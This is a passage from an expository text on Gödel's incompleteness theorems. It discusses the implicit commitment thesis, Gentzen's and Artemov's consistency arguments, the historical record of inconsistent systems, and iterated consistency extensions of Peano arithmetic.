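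Defenders of the implicit commitment thesis object that consistency is a special case. They argue that a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would be no reason to abandon PA, but a contradiction would, so a person who trusts the axioms already relies on there being no contradiction. Walter Dean replied in 2015 by describing people who accept a theory for a coherent reason that does not oblige them to accept anything its axioms do not prove. He calls a theory epistemically stable if such a reason exists. A single stable theory to which Gödel's theorems apply would refute the thesis as a general claim.

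Dean discussed two such rationales, William Tait's account of finitism and Daniel Isaacson's thesis about PA. *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core* (Nicolai and Piazza, 2019) added a third, Edward Nelson's doubts about induction.

### Tait's finitism

Finitists hold that the secure part of mathematics deals with finite objects that we can construct step by step, without assuming an infinite totality of them. Tait argued in 1981 that this part coincides with primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA). The primitive recursive functions, such as addition, multiplication and exponentiation, are those we can define from a few trivial ones by substitution and recursion. Recursion defines a function by giving its value at 0 and its value at n + 1 in terms of its value at n. The axioms of PRA are the defining equations of all these functions and induction for formulas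 without quantifiers.

Tait's justification starts from the idea that a number is the form of a finite sequence. The basic operation is to extend a sequence by one item, and recursion repeats an operation once for each item. A finitist who already understands a function h can therefore see that a function defined from h by recursion always has a value. This justifies each axiom of PRA individually, but not the claim that all of them hold. Stating that claim requires the general notion of a function, which Tait holds that finitists lack. They can therefore use any part of PRA, but they cannot consider it as a whole and conclude that it is consistent.

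Dean's argument also relies on a theorem of Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy that, over elementary arithmetic (EA), a theory weaker than PRA, uniform reflection for EA is equivalent to the full induction schema of PA. Induction for formulas with two blocks of quantifiers is already enough to define the Ackermann function, which is computable but grows faster than every primitive recursive function. A finitist who accepted uniform reflection would therefore have to accept functions that are not finitist by Tait's analysis.

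This result does not show that Con(PRA) itself is too strong for a finitist. If PRA is consistent, adding Con(PRA) does not make any faster-growing function available. The case for withholding Con(PRA) depends on Tait's claim that finitists cannot survey PRA.

Brauer uses the same claim to defend the implicit commitment thesis. His version covers only people who accept a theory under some description of its axioms, so it does not cover the finitist, who has no description of PRA that they could accept. The restriction has a reason independent of this example, since nobody can grasp infinitely many axioms except through a description. But he thereby concedes that a person can accept every axiom of a theory, one at a time, without any commitment to its consistency. Anyone who understands the definition of PRA given above can survey the axioms, so they are not in this position.

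### Isaacson's thesis and Goodstein's theorem

Isaacson's rationale covers the whole of PA. In papers of 1987 and 1992, he argued that PA is complete for purely arithmetical truth. He calls a sentence arithmetical if it is in the language of arithmetic and we can perceive its truth or falsity directly from our grasp of the structure of the numbers, or from other arithmetical sentences. Richard Dedekind described this structure using zero, the successor function and induction for every property, and any two structures that fit his description have the same form. According to Isaacson, PA captures the purely arithmetical content of Dedekind's analysis.

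He excludes G because its truth is not evident from its arithmetical content. To see that G is true, he argues, we must understand that it expresses its own unprovability in PA, and we must recognise that PA is consistent. Provability and consistency are "hidden" concepts in that G does not mention them, but we need them to see that it is true.

Goodstein's theorem is an example from ordinary mathematics. We write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way. We then replace every 2 by a 3 and subtract 1, write the result in base 3 in the same way, replace every 3 by a 4 and subtract 1, and so on. If we start with 4 = 2², the next term is 3³ − 1 = 26, which is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 in base 3. The following terms are 2·4² + 2·4 + 2 − 1 = 41, then 60, then 83. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. The number of steps this takes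 when starting from 4 has more than 120 million digits.

The proof uses ordinals, which continue the series of natural numbers into the infinite. The first infinite ordinal is ω. If we put ω in place of the base in each term, the sequence 4, 26, 41, 60 becomes

ω^ω, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1, ω²·2 + ω·2.

Changing the base does not change the ordinal, and subtracting 1 lowers it. No sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, so the original sequence must reach 0. All the ordinals in the proof are smaller than ε₀, the first ordinal greater than all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), and so on.

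Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove Goodstein's theorem if PA is consistent. As with G, PA still proves each instance, because a finite calculation confirms that the Goodstein sequence from any particular starting number reaches 0. The theorem mentions only natural numbers, but the usual reason for believing it is a fact about infinite ordinals, so Isaacson does not count it as purely arithmetical.

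Someone who accepts uniform reflection for PA is likewise accepting a principle about an infinite ordering, though this is not obvious from its statement. Gerhard Gentzen showed that PA proves induction along the ordinals up to each member of the series ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), …, and PA can prove that it does so for every member. Uniform reflection then yields induction up to ε₀. Conversely, PA with induction up to ε₀ proves uniform reflection for PA.

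Nicolai and Piazza doubt that Isaacson has found the boundary between the finite and the infinite. PA proves induction along orderings far longer than ω, so it is unclear why infinitary concepts should enter only at ε₀. They also observe that his criterion seems to exclude Goldbach's conjecture, since nobody perceives its truth or falsity directly from the structure of the numbers.

Isaacson's thesis is about where the evidence for G comes from. Even if it is right, it allows a person to accept G on non-arithmetical grounds, and it does not imply that someone who has those grounds may ignore them. Brauer's reply relies on this point. He grants that a very intelligent animal might reason with the axioms of PA without having the general concept of a proof, and that such an animal would have no commitment to reflection. He therefore restricts his thesis to creatures that have the concept, which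 thousands of mathematics students acquire every year.

Brauer's reply covers only part of what Isaacson said we need. A student who understands proofs can see what G expresses, but they must also see that PA is consistent, and they cannot learn that from the concept of a proof. Brauer has to rely on his argument from mathematical certainty for that, and someone unsure of consistency would not accept its premise about the axioms.

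### Nelson's doubts about exponentiation

Nelson accepted addition and multiplication but did not believe that 2ⁿ exists for every number n. Counting up to 2ⁿ takes 2ⁿ steps, so anyone who claims that the count ends already assumes that 2ⁿ exists. The usual proof that 2ⁿ always exists uses induction. Nelson distrusted induction for properties like this one because it treats the numbers as a completed totality when the existence of some of them is in question. In 2011 he claimed that arithmetic is inconsistent.

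Nicolai and Piazza use S¹₂ as a theory that meets Nelson's standards. S¹₂ is the theory of polynomial-time computation that Łełyk and Nicolai used as a base for their derivation, and it is consistent with the claim that some powers of 2 do not exist. Nicolai and Piazza show that a person who accepts S¹₂ and adds even a uniform reflection principle for pure logic obtains all of PA, which proves that 2ⁿ exists for every n.

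As in Cieśliński's proposal about trusting logic, reflection turns logic's proofs of the individual instances into induction for a formula φ. The obvious proof of φ(m) starts from φ(0) and moves up one number at a time, so it takes m steps. This is far too long for S¹₂ to handle, since a 20-digit binary number can be as large as a million. But a technique of Robert Solovay's produces a formula J that implies φ and has the property that if J holds of x, it also holds of 2x and 2x + 1. One can then prove J(m) by working through the binary digits of m, which takes about 20 steps for a million. S¹₂ can verify that such a proof exists for every m. By reflection, J holds of every number, and therefore φ does too.

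In this example, reflection contradicts the person's reason for accepting no more than they do. Anyone who shares Nelson's doubts must refuse the principle that whatever logic proves is so, at least for formulas of unlimited complexity. They also have no proof of Con(Q), the consistency of Robinson arithmetic, from principles they accept. They doubt the methods others use to establish consistency, so in withholding Con(Q) they are doing more than noting where the evidence for it comes from. But they do not accept PA, so Nelson's position offers no guidance to someone who does.

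### Łełyk and Nicolai's challenge

If Łełyk and Nicolai's two principles about commitment are correct, none of these theories is stable. Their derivation of uniform reflection applies to any theory that contains S¹₂, so even followers of Nelson would be committed to PA. They would find it hard to object that the derivation uses methods they reject, because the proof conversions it relies on take only polynomial time.

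A defender of stability can deny Invariance, the principle that commitments carry over when the axioms are rewritten. One reason to deny it comes from Isaacson's thesis, on which the structure of the numbers makes the original axioms of PA evident but not the small reflection instances that the derivation adds. The defender must then accept that two axiom systems with the same theorems can carry different commitments, even when a person can easily translate between them.

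### The semantic core

Nicolai and Piazza agree with Dean that accepting T need not commit anyone to Con(T), but they think it always brings some commitment, which they divide into a fixed part and a variable part. The fixed part, which they call the semantic core, consists of the compositional axioms for a truth predicate Tr and the statement that all the non-logical axioms of T are true. It does not include induction for formulas that contain Tr. The variable part depends on why someone accepts T. It is empty for a follower of Isaacson, but it includes reflection principles and much more for a follower of Feferman, who extends induction to formulas that contain Tr.

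Graham Leigh proved in 2015 that adding the semantic core to any theory containing EA yields no new theorems in the theory's own language. Someone who withholds Con(PA) can therefore still agree that every axiom of PA is true and that every rule of inference leads from truths to truths. Tarski's argument for consistency starts from the same two claims, but getting from single steps to proofs of any length requires further principles, such as induction for "true", which they can decline to accept.

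Isaacson and Feferman disagree mainly about whether someone who accepts PA has a good reason to decline induction for formulas containing "true". Isaacson regards any instance of induction with new vocabulary as going beyond arithmetic. But he justifies PA by a conception of the numbers on which induction holds for every property, and someone who finds "true" meaningful will want to know why it does not express a property. If the only answer is that the resulting theorems would not be purely arithmetical, that shows that Con(PA) belongs to another subject but gives no reason to doubt it.

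The semantic core fits some of the examples better than others. For S¹₂, Nicolai and Piazza only conjecture that the core adds no new theorems. The core is also hard to reconcile with Tait's account. To accept that all the axioms of PRA are true, a finitist would have to survey them all, and Tait thinks that finitists cannot recognise the validity of PRA because they cannot do this.

Colclough questions whether any part as large as the semantic core should be fixed. Consider an alternative theory that has full induction for Tr and the statement that all axioms of PA are true, but replaces the compositional axioms with a separate equivalence for each arithmetical formula A(x):

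∀x[Tr(⌜A(ẋ)⌝) ↔ A(x)].

This theory is also conservative over PA. It permits induction on the length of proofs but does not prove the general claim that the rules preserve truth. The semantic core proves that claim but does not permit the induction. Together they prove Con(PA), so a person who wants PA to be stable can accept either one but not both. Isaacson's view gives no reason to prefer one, since both use a notion of truth that he would not call arithmetical. On Colclough's analysis, accepting a theory involves choosing how much to assume about truth and how far to extend induction, and a person's reason for accepting the axioms may settle neither choice.

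### Halbach's example of reflecting on logic

Besides IRT, Halbach gives another example of a reasonable theory that the thesis would forbid people to accept. He finds this theory natural for proving that logic is sound. The contradiction appears only after infinitely many acts of reflection.

The starting theory, R₀, is PA with a truth predicate, full induction for it, and the compositional axioms for "not", "and" and "for every". The compositional axioms cover all sentences, including those that contain "true". R₀ proves that everything provable in logic is true, and it is conservative over PA.

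Let R₁ be R₀ plus the statement that every theorem of R₀ is true, let R₂ be R₁ plus the same statement about R₁, and so on. According to the implicit commitment thesis, anyone who accepts one of these theories is committed to the next. To see where this leads, consider the series

M, "M is true", "'M is true' is true", …,

where the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence M that is equivalent to "some member of this series is not true". The argument, which goes back to Vann McGee, runs roughly as follows:

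1. Suppose ¬M. Then every member of the series is true, including M.
2. Each member after M states that the previous one is true. Since these are all true, the axiom for ∀ implies that "every member of the series is true" is itself true.
3. R₀ proves that this generalisation is equivalent to ¬M, so in R₁ the equivalence is true. Hence ¬M is true and M is not, which contradicts the first step. R₁ therefore proves M.
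4. R₂ proves that M is true, R₃ proves that "M is true" is true, and so on.

Let R be the union of all these theories. For each member of the series, R proves that it is true, but R also proves M, which implies that some member is not true. R is therefore ω-inconsistent. If we accept uniform reflection for R, we can conclude that every member is true, which contradicts M.

As with IRT, every arithmetical theorem of R is true. A defender of the thesis can still call R₀ unreasonable, or hold that the commitments end before the limit. Halbach says that assessing the objection requires more examples and a sharper version of the thesis. The objection does not count against accepting Gödel sentences, because R remains consistent when we add Con(R), for the same reason as IRT does.

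### Wittgenstein and truth as provability in a system

The positions discussed so far allow that G may be true for reasons outside T. Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on Gödel suggest a more radical view, that "true" means only "provable in some system". He drafted the best-known remarks in 1937 and 1938, and they appeared after his death as an appendix to *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*. In one paragraph, an imagined speaker claims to have a sentence P that is true but unprovable in Russell's system, the logic of *Principia Mathematica*. Wittgenstein asks in what sense P is true. If "true in Russell's system" means "proved in Russell's system", P is not true in Russell's system. If P is true in a different system, it is no surprise that Russell's does not prove it.

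Azerki (2026) recounts in *Wittgenstein's Reception of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* that early commentators dismissed Wittgenstein's remarks because they thought he had misunderstood the syntactic nature of Gödel's proof. Wittgenstein discusses what P means and whether it is true, but the published theorem depends on neither.

In 2000, Juliet Floyd and Hilary Putnam defended part of Wittgenstein's paragraph on mathematical grounds. Wittgenstein had written that anyone who found a proof of ¬P in Russell's system would have to give up reading P as "P is unprovable". Floyd and Putnam pointed out that if the system is consistent and proves ¬P, it has only non-standard models. In these models, the formula for "x codes a proof" no longer picks out actual proofs, so P can't be translated as "P is unprovable".

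This answers the charge that Wittgenstein simply blundered, but it does not show that truth is provability. A person who discovers that their system proves ¬P can instead keep reading its sentences as statements about the ordinary numbers and conclude that one of the axioms is false. That is the natural view of PA + ¬Con(PA).

Azerki thinks that both critics and defenders have paid too much attention to the mathematics. On her reading, Wittgenstein used Gödel's theorem as a case study of how words like "true" and "proof" tempt people into metaphysical pictures when they describe a proof in prose, and he offered no rival theory of truth. In a notebook from 1938–39, he imagines pressing someone to decide whether to accept a proposition for which they have no use, and he comes close to saying that "the Gödelian reason" for deciding is stupid. Azerki gives this remark little weight. If she is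 right, Wittgenstein did not hold that truth is provability, and defenders of that view cannot cite him as an authority for it.

That view has trouble with a Π1 sentence whose check every number passes. If T is ω-consistent, G is such a sentence, and T + G and T + ¬G are both consistent. If provability in any consistent system were enough for truth, G and ¬G would both be true. If only provability in T counts, neither is true, even though no number fails the check. A defender of the view could reply that "every number passes" has no meaning beyond the individual calculations and the proofs people give.

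But then, to be consistent, they must also treat the unprovability of G as a claim that holds only relative to a system. "T does not prove G" is also a Π1 sentence, and Q proves it equivalent to G, so someone who says that G is not true because T does not prove it has asserted a sentence from which G follows. The claim they can make about G without adopting stronger axioms is the conditional "if T is consistent, then G".

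## What grounds there are for believing a system consistent

Con(T) is the statement that no derivation from the axioms of T ends in 0 = 1. Searching for such a derivation could refute Con(T) but can't prove it. The evidence for Con(T) comes mainly from proofs in other systems and from long experience with the axioms.

### The set-theoretic proof

The consistency of PA is a theorem by the usual standards of mathematics. ZFC proves that the set of natural numbers exists and satisfies every axiom of PA, and a theory with a model has no contradictions. Chow (2018), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, notes that much weaker axioms than ZFC suffice. Mathematicians accept the same kind of proof elsewhere, for example when they use the complex numbers to show that the axioms for algebraically closed fields are consistent.

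This is a version of the argument from the truth of the axioms, and it is limited as evidence in the same way. ZFC contains a translation of PA, so if PA were inconsistent, ZFC would be too, and it would still prove Con(PA). A doubter must grant more than an endless series of numbers, which the definition of PA already assumes by allowing strings of symbols of any length. According to Chow, they must also grant that every formula of arithmetic, however many alternating quantifiers it has, expresses a meaningful property of numbers.

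In a 2010 lecture, the Fields Medallist Vladimir Voevodsky took seriously the possibility that Peano arithmetic (PA) is inconsistent. He noted that properties defined by formulas of PA can be uncomputable, so if someone proved both P and ¬P, there might be no way to calculate which is true. Chow sees how this could lead a person to wonder whether P means anything.

### Gentzen's proof

In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen published a proof of the consistency of arithmetic that does not rely on the truth of complicated formulas. It works by removing detours from proofs. A proof takes a detour when it establishes a lemma A and then uses it to prove B, although A may be much more complicated than B. A proof without detours contains only formulas that are parts of its conclusion. A proof of 0 = 1 without detours would therefore consist only of simple equations. Since the rules never lead from true equations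 to a false one, no such proof exists.

Induction makes the detours hard to remove. In *Did Gentzen Prove the Consistency of Arithmetic?*, Waxman explains the solution through a later version by Kurt Schütte, who replaced induction with a rule that infers ∀x A(x) from the infinitely many premises A(0), A(1), A(2), …. Every proof in PA then becomes an infinite tree whose height is an ordinal smaller than ω + ω. Removing the most complicated lemmas can raise the height from α to ω^α. The lemmas in a proof have only finitely many levels of complexity, so after finitely many rounds none remain. The height is then at most a finite tower of ω's with the original ordinal on top, and every such tower is smaller than ε₀.

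Gentzen's own version deals only with finite proofs:

1. Assign an ordinal below ε₀ to each proof in PA.
2. Describe a procedure that turns any proof of a contradiction into another proof of a contradiction with a smaller ordinal.
3. If PA had a proof of a contradiction, repeating the procedure would produce an endless descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀. No such sequence exists, so PA is consistent.

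The ordinals here can be finite expressions such as ω² + ω·3 + 5, which a program can compare, rather than infinite objects. It is easy to see why a descending sequence that starts at ω·3 + 5 must end. It can take at most five steps before it drops below ω·3, say to ω·2 + n. The number n may be enormous, but the sequence then has at most n steps before it drops below ω·2, and so on until it reaches 0. Sequences that start at ω² or ω^ω repeat this pattern at higher levels.

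Primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) can carry out the whole proof except for the claim that no such sequence descends forever. Gentzen therefore needs only PRA plus induction up to ε₀ for formulas without quantifiers. PA proves induction for every arithmetical formula, but only up to ordinals below ε₀. Waxman describes the difference as a trade-off between the "width" of induction, meaning the range of formulas it covers, and its "height", meaning how far it goes along the ordinals. Gentzen's theory has more height than PA but less width, and neither theory contains the other, so the second incompleteness theorem does not rule out his proof.

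### Whether Gentzen's proof can raise anyone's confidence

In the 1936 paper, which Szabo translated in *Gentzen's Consistency Proofs* (1967), Gentzen held that no consistency proof can be absolute, because it only reduces the correctness of some forms of inference to the correctness of others. He concluded that a proof is worth having only if the forms it uses are considerably more secure than the ones it justifies. He thought his induction met this standard, but he admitted that its most critical point was the step from one level of ordinals to the next. We can picture the first few levels in detail and later ones only remotely, but he argued that the method of moving up stays the same. He called the result a "real vindication" of the disputable parts of number theory.

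Hermann Weyl reportedly joked that Gentzen had justified induction up to ω by using induction up to ε₀, a far larger ordinal. Tarski is said to have remarked that the proof raised his confidence by an epsilon, a pun on ε₀ and the usual symbol for a tiny quantity. Wright made the objection seriously in 1994, arguing that understanding the ordinals up to ε₀ builds on understanding the natural numbers, so anyone who trusts the proof already accepts that the concept of number is coherent.

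Waxman replies that this conflates two kinds of understanding. To accept Gentzen's assumption, a person must understand a long ordering but needs to trust induction along it only for simple formulas, which they could do while doubting induction for complicated ones. Gentzen's proof also rules out some positions that were reasonable before 1936. A person could then have thought that PA was inconsistent but that PRA with induction up to ε₀ was consistent. The proof shows that a contradiction in PA would yield one in the other theory too.

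Waxman still denies that the proof is a real vindication. He looks for a philosophical position that supports Gentzen's assumption without supporting PA more directly, and he finds none:

- Finitists, on Tait's account, can accept only what PRA proves. Georg Kreisel's more generous account of finitism also stops short of ε₀.
- Predicativists reject definitions of a set that refer to a totality containing it, but they usually take the numbers described by PA for granted.
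- Constructivists accept Heyting arithmetic, which has the axioms of PA but a weaker logic. Gödel and Gentzen had already shown by elementary means that PA is consistent if Heyting arithmetic is, so a constructivist can reach Con(PA) without ordinals.

Chow is more favourable. He points out that mathematicians accepted the Graph Minor Theorem, whose proof uses a far stronger induction than Gentzen's, and that rejecting Gentzen's reasoning would put many routine arguments in doubt. He also reports a result that Harvey Friedman announced in 2015 but did not formally publish. According to this result, if PA is inconsistent, then so is a weak base theory together with the familiar principle that every bounded infinite sequence of rational numbers has a subsequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another. A contradiction in PA would therefore also affect ordinary analysis.

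How much Gentzen's proof helps depends on what a person doubts. It is best suited to someone who shares Voevodsky's worry about complicated formulas. But the usual proof that decreasing sequences of ordinals below each tower of ω's must end uses induction on formulas that become more complicated as the tower grows, which is the kind of reasoning this person distrusts. Gentzen's proof gives them a new reason to believe Con(PA) only if they accept his picture of the ordinals directly. Someone who believes the proof's assumption only because PA or set theory supports it learns how a contradiction in PA would show up elsewhere, but gains little confidence that there isn't one.

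### Why a proof of Con(T) in T would be no evidence

A proof of Con(T) in T itself would show that T is inconsistent, because the second theorem implies that a consistent T cannot prove Con(T). An inconsistent T proves every sentence, including Con(T).

The theorem does not apply to some weak systems, and Dan Willard has studied consistent ones that prove their own consistency. Such a proof does not help someone who doubts the system, since they would expect to find it whether or not their doubts were correct. Evidence for consistency must be less likely to turn up if the system is inconsistent. A proof in T that T is inconsistent is also unreliable, as T\* = PA + ¬Con(PA) shows.

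### Artemov's claim that PA proves its own consistency

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that PA does prove its own consistency and that the sentence Con(PA) misrepresents what consistency is. Hilbert wanted to show that no finite sequence of formulas is a derivation of a contradiction. The quantifier in Con(PA) ranges over all elements of a model, and in a non-standard model some of these do not code finite sequences. Artemov therefore represents consistency by a scheme, the infinite list of sentences

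¬Prf(0, ⌜0 = 1⌝), ¬Prf(1, ⌜0 = 1⌝), ¬Prf(2, ⌜0 = 1⌝), …

PA proves each of these whether or not it is consistent. Artemov asks for more than a separate proof of each. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), he defines a proof of a scheme F(0), F(1), F(2), … as a pair:

- a selector, which is a primitive recursive function s such that s(n) codes a proof of F(n) in PA, for each n;
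- a verifier, which is a proof in PA that s succeeds for every number.

He argues that mathematicians already use such proofs. One example is the textbook proof of complete induction, the principle that if a property holds of a number whenever it holds of all smaller ones, it holds of every number. The proof is a method that works for each formula in turn.

His selector for consistency takes a derivation d in PA and computes a number n that bounds the complexity of the formulas in d. Arithmetic cannot define truth for all its formulas, but for each n it can define truth for formulas of complexity up to n. Using this definition, PA proves by induction on the lines of d that every line is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, it isn't one of the lines. PA can also prove that this method always yields a correct proof.

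This does not contradict Gödel's theorem, because the verifier proves only

∀x Prov(⌜¬Prf(ẋ, ⌜0 = 1⌝)⌝),

which means that for every x, PA proves that x does not code a proof of 0 = 1. To remove the outer Prov and obtain Con(PA), one needs an instance of uniform reflection that a consistent PA does not prove. Artemov also identifies the proofs that Gödel's theorem does exclude. If all the proofs supplied by a selector used axioms from one finite part of PA, then PA would prove the corresponding general sentence. A selector for consistency has to use induction for more and more complicated formulas as the derivations become more complicated.

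The method has a definite limit. Artemov credits Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire with the observation that PA cannot prove the consistency of PA + Con(PA) in this sense. The reason is short. Suppose PA proves that for every x, PA proves that x does not code a contradiction in T. If some x did code one, PA would prove this too, by calculation, so PA would be inconsistent. PA therefore proves

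Con(PA) → Con(T).

If T is PA + Con(PA), then T would prove its own consistency, which a consistent T can't do. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, describes this as a firm upper limit on the programme, but also shows that the method reaches some systems stronger than PA. These systems add "slow" consistency statements, which are weaker than Con(PA) but still not provable in PA. Gadsby suggests that selector proofs may be useful for establishing relative consistency, meaning that one system is consistent if another is. When T is PA itself, the displayed implication is the trivial claim that PA is consistent if PA is consistent.

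Artemov discusses the common objection that PA would prove the scheme even if it were inconsistent. He answers that a consistency proof consists of an informal mathematical argument, which would fail if PA were inconsistent, and its formalization in PA, which only certifies that the argument uses no outside assumptions. He needs the informal component because PA also verifies a selector that gives no reason to think PA is consistent. This selector checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If it does not, the selector supplies the ordinary calculation, and if it does, the selector uses the contradiction to derive the required sentence. Artemov excludes this selector by requiring the informal argument to be genuine. He points out that the usual view also relies on an informal judgement when it excludes Rosser's provability predicate, whose consistency statement PA proves.

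The comparison is fair regarding the choice of definitions. But the formal part cannot distinguish a good selector from the trick, so all the evidence has to come from the informal argument, which is Tarski's argument from true axioms applied to one derivation at a time. That argument assumes induction for formulas of every complexity, so it gives no evidence to someone who doubts that induction.

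Artemov's objection to Con(PA) is also open to question. The difficulty about non-standard elements affects every general theorem of arithmetic, including x + y = y + x, and mathematicians do not usually conclude that the universal sentence fails to express the law. Con(PA), read as a statement about the ordinary numbers, is true exactly when PA is consistent in Hilbert's sense. People who ask whether PA is consistent want to know whether any derivation ends in 0 = 1. The individual sentences of the scheme give them very little information, because anyone who has a particular derivation can see whether it ends in 0 = 1 by reading the last line.

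### Experience and the systems that failed

Giuseppe Peano published his axioms in 1889, and logicians have studied the present formal version since about 1930 without finding a contradiction. How strongly this supports consistency depends on how quickly contradictions are found when they exist. Four well-known systems by leading logicians, all of which turned out to be inconsistent, give some idea of how long it takes.

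| System | Published | Who derived a contradiction | Time it stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottlob Frege, *Basic Laws of Arithmetic*, volume 1 | 1893 | Bertrand Russell, 1902 | 9 years |
| Alonzo Church, foundation for logic | 1932 | Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser, 1935 | 3 years |
| W. V. Quine, *Mathematical Logic*, first edition | 1940 | Rosser, 1942 | 2 years |
| Per Martin-Löf, type theory | 1971 | Jean-Yves Girard, 1972 | about 1 year |

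The contradictions in all four systems were versions of paradoxes about self-application or unlimited totalities. Frege assumed that every condition determines a collection, and Russell derived a contradiction from the collection of all collections that are not members of themselves. Church allowed functions to apply to any function, including themselves. He revised his axioms in 1933, but Kleene and Rosser's argument showed that the revision was inconsistent too. Quine let too many classes be members of other classes, and Martin-Löf included a type of all types, which belonged to itself. PA is only about numbers and makes no comparable assumption.

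PA has lasted about ten times as long as Frege's system, with far more people using it. If it contained a contradiction as easy to find as these four, someone would very probably have found it. The record is much weaker evidence against contradictions whose shortest derivation is very long, or that depend on induction for formulas more complicated than any mathematician has had reason to use. Experience is therefore stronger evidence for the consistency of the part of PA that people use than for the consistency of the whole.

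A more modest goal is to rule out only the contradictions short enough to matter in practice. For a given n, a finite check can determine whether PA has a proof of a contradiction with fewer than n symbols, but the number of cases grows exponentially with n. Chow reports that PA has much shorter proofs that no such contradiction exists, with length bounded by a power of n, but these don't help someone who doubts PA. Pavel Pudlák and others conjecture that no power of n bounds the length of such proofs in the weaker systems that this person might trust. If they are right, any proof short enough to write down in such a system would exclude only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself.

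### Nelson's claim of 2011

Edward Nelson, whose distrust of induction led him to doubt exponentiation, made the most prominent recent attempt to find a contradiction. In 2011 he announced a proof that PA, and even a small fragment of PRA, is inconsistent. Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found a fatal error. Nelson withdrew the claim but maintained that the consistency of PA was still an open problem.

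Nelson's argument used a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's about the shortest program that outputs a given number. For each consistent theory there is a length L such that the theory never proves that any particular number's shortest program is longer than L. L must be greater than the complexity of the theory. Tao pointed out in an online discussion that Nelson kept L fixed while applying the theorem to a long series of restricted theories. There were more than 2^L of these theories, so some had to have complexity greater than L, and Chaitin's theorem no longer applied to those.

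The episode is only slight evidence that PA is consistent, since one failed argument for a contradiction doesn't rule out a successful one. It does show that a claimed contradiction can be checked publicly. Tao found the problem from an outline, without having to settle whether numbers exist.

### PA and more ambitious theories

A derivation of 0 = 1 in T would prove T inconsistent, and a computer could check it. T would also be shown inconsistent if it proved a Π1 sentence such as Goldbach's conjecture and a calculation then found a counterexample. No comparable evidence could establish that T is consistent. Chow imagines a strict formalist who recognises correct formal proofs but refuses to draw any conclusion from them about what manipulating symbols will produce. This person has no conclusive reason to believe that PA is consistent, or that a program searching for positive whole numbers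 with a² = 2b² will never find any, even though they can follow the proof that √2 is irrational. Anyone who relies on that proof to predict that the search will fail already accepts that mathematical reasoning can support claims about an endless search. The remaining question is which assumptions they accept.

A person can reasonably accept enough to be confident of Con(PA) but not of Con(T) for a stronger T. Any contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in ZFC, so it would be incoherent to think Con(ZFC) more probable than Con(PA). There are also more kinds of evidence for Con(PA). Rathjen, in *The art of ordinal analysis*, describes how proof theorists have followed Gentzen in using ordinals to measure the "consistency strength" of theories. But Waxman notes that they have not yet determined the ordinal even for full second-order arithmetic, which adds sets of numbers to PA and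 is still far weaker than ZFC. Set theory has its own intuitive picture, in which sets form in stages from sets already formed, but fewer people find this as clear as the series 0, 1, 2, …

Set theorists have also proposed adding axioms to ZFC under which extremely large infinite sets exist. Hugh Woodin has predicted that nobody will find a contradiction in ZFC plus the axiom that there are infinitely many Woodin cardinals. Waxman is agnostic about whether that theory is consistent, though he believes that PA is. There is a precedent for caution, because in 1971 Kenneth Kunen derived a contradiction from ZFC and a still stronger axiom that William Reinhardt had proposed a few years earlier. Kunen's result gave no reason to doubt PA, since his derivation used assumptions about infinite sets that cannot be stated in PA.

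## How far repeated acceptance of Gödel sentences leads

A person who accepts Con(PA) as well as PA reasons from a larger system, PA + Con(PA). A program can list this system's axioms too, so the system has its own canonical Gödel sentence, which it does not prove if it is consistent. Whatever led the person to accept Con(PA) seems to support the consistency of the larger system too, and they can take the same step again.

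### The sequence of theories

Let T₀ be PA, and let each later theory add the consistency of the one before:

T₁ = T₀ + Con(T₀), T₂ = T₁ + Con(T₁), T₃ = T₂ + Con(T₂), …

If PA is sound, then Con(T₀) is true, so T₁ is sound. Con(T₁) is then true as well, and so on. Every theory in the sequence is therefore consistent, and by the second incompleteness theorem none proves its own consistency. So each theory after T₀ proves something its predecessor does not.

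Every Tₙ is consistent if PA proves no false Σ1 sentence, so PA does not have to be fully sound. Consistency of the starting theory alone would not be enough. A sequence that starts from T\* = PA + ¬Con(PA) becomes inconsistent at the first step, because T\* refutes Con(T\*). Suppose instead that Tₙ proves no false Σ1 sentence. Then Tₙ is consistent and Con(Tₙ) is true. If Tₙ₊₁ proved a false Σ1 sentence S, then Tₙ would prove "Tₙ is inconsistent or S", which is also false and is equivalent to a Σ1 sentence. So Tₙ₊₁ proves no false Σ1 sentence either. This argument can be formalized in PA, and uniform reflection for PA supplies its starting point. A person who accepts uniform reflection for PA once can therefore derive the consistency of every Tₙ.

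Let T_ω be the theory that contains all the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂, …. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so any contradiction in T_ω would already be a contradiction in some Tₙ. T_ω proves each of the sentences Con(T₀), Con(T₁), Con(T₂), …, but if it is consistent, it does not prove that Tₙ is consistent for every n, because that generalisation is equivalent to Con(T_ω). To extend the sequence further, the person must again move from the instances to the generalisation. Adding Con(T_ω) gives the theory at stage ω + 1, and the sequence continues through ω + 2, ω·2 and ω² to larger ordinals.

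### Why later stages need a notation

Con(T_ω) is a sentence of arithmetic, so it cannot refer directly to an infinite set of axioms. It has to use a formula that describes them, such as "x is an output of this program". Different programs can list the same axioms, and the resulting consistency statements need not be equivalent in PA.

Logicians usually describe the stages with a system of notations called O, which Stephen Kleene devised. It has a notation for 0 and two ways of forming others:

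- If a is a notation for a stage, suc(a) is a notation for the next stage.
- If a program e outputs notations for longer and longer stages on inputs 0, 1, 2, …, each building on the one before, lim(e) is a notation for the first stage after all of them.

Write T(a) for the theory with notation a. Then T(suc(a)) is T(a) + Con(T(a)), and T(lim(e)) combines the theories whose notations e outputs.

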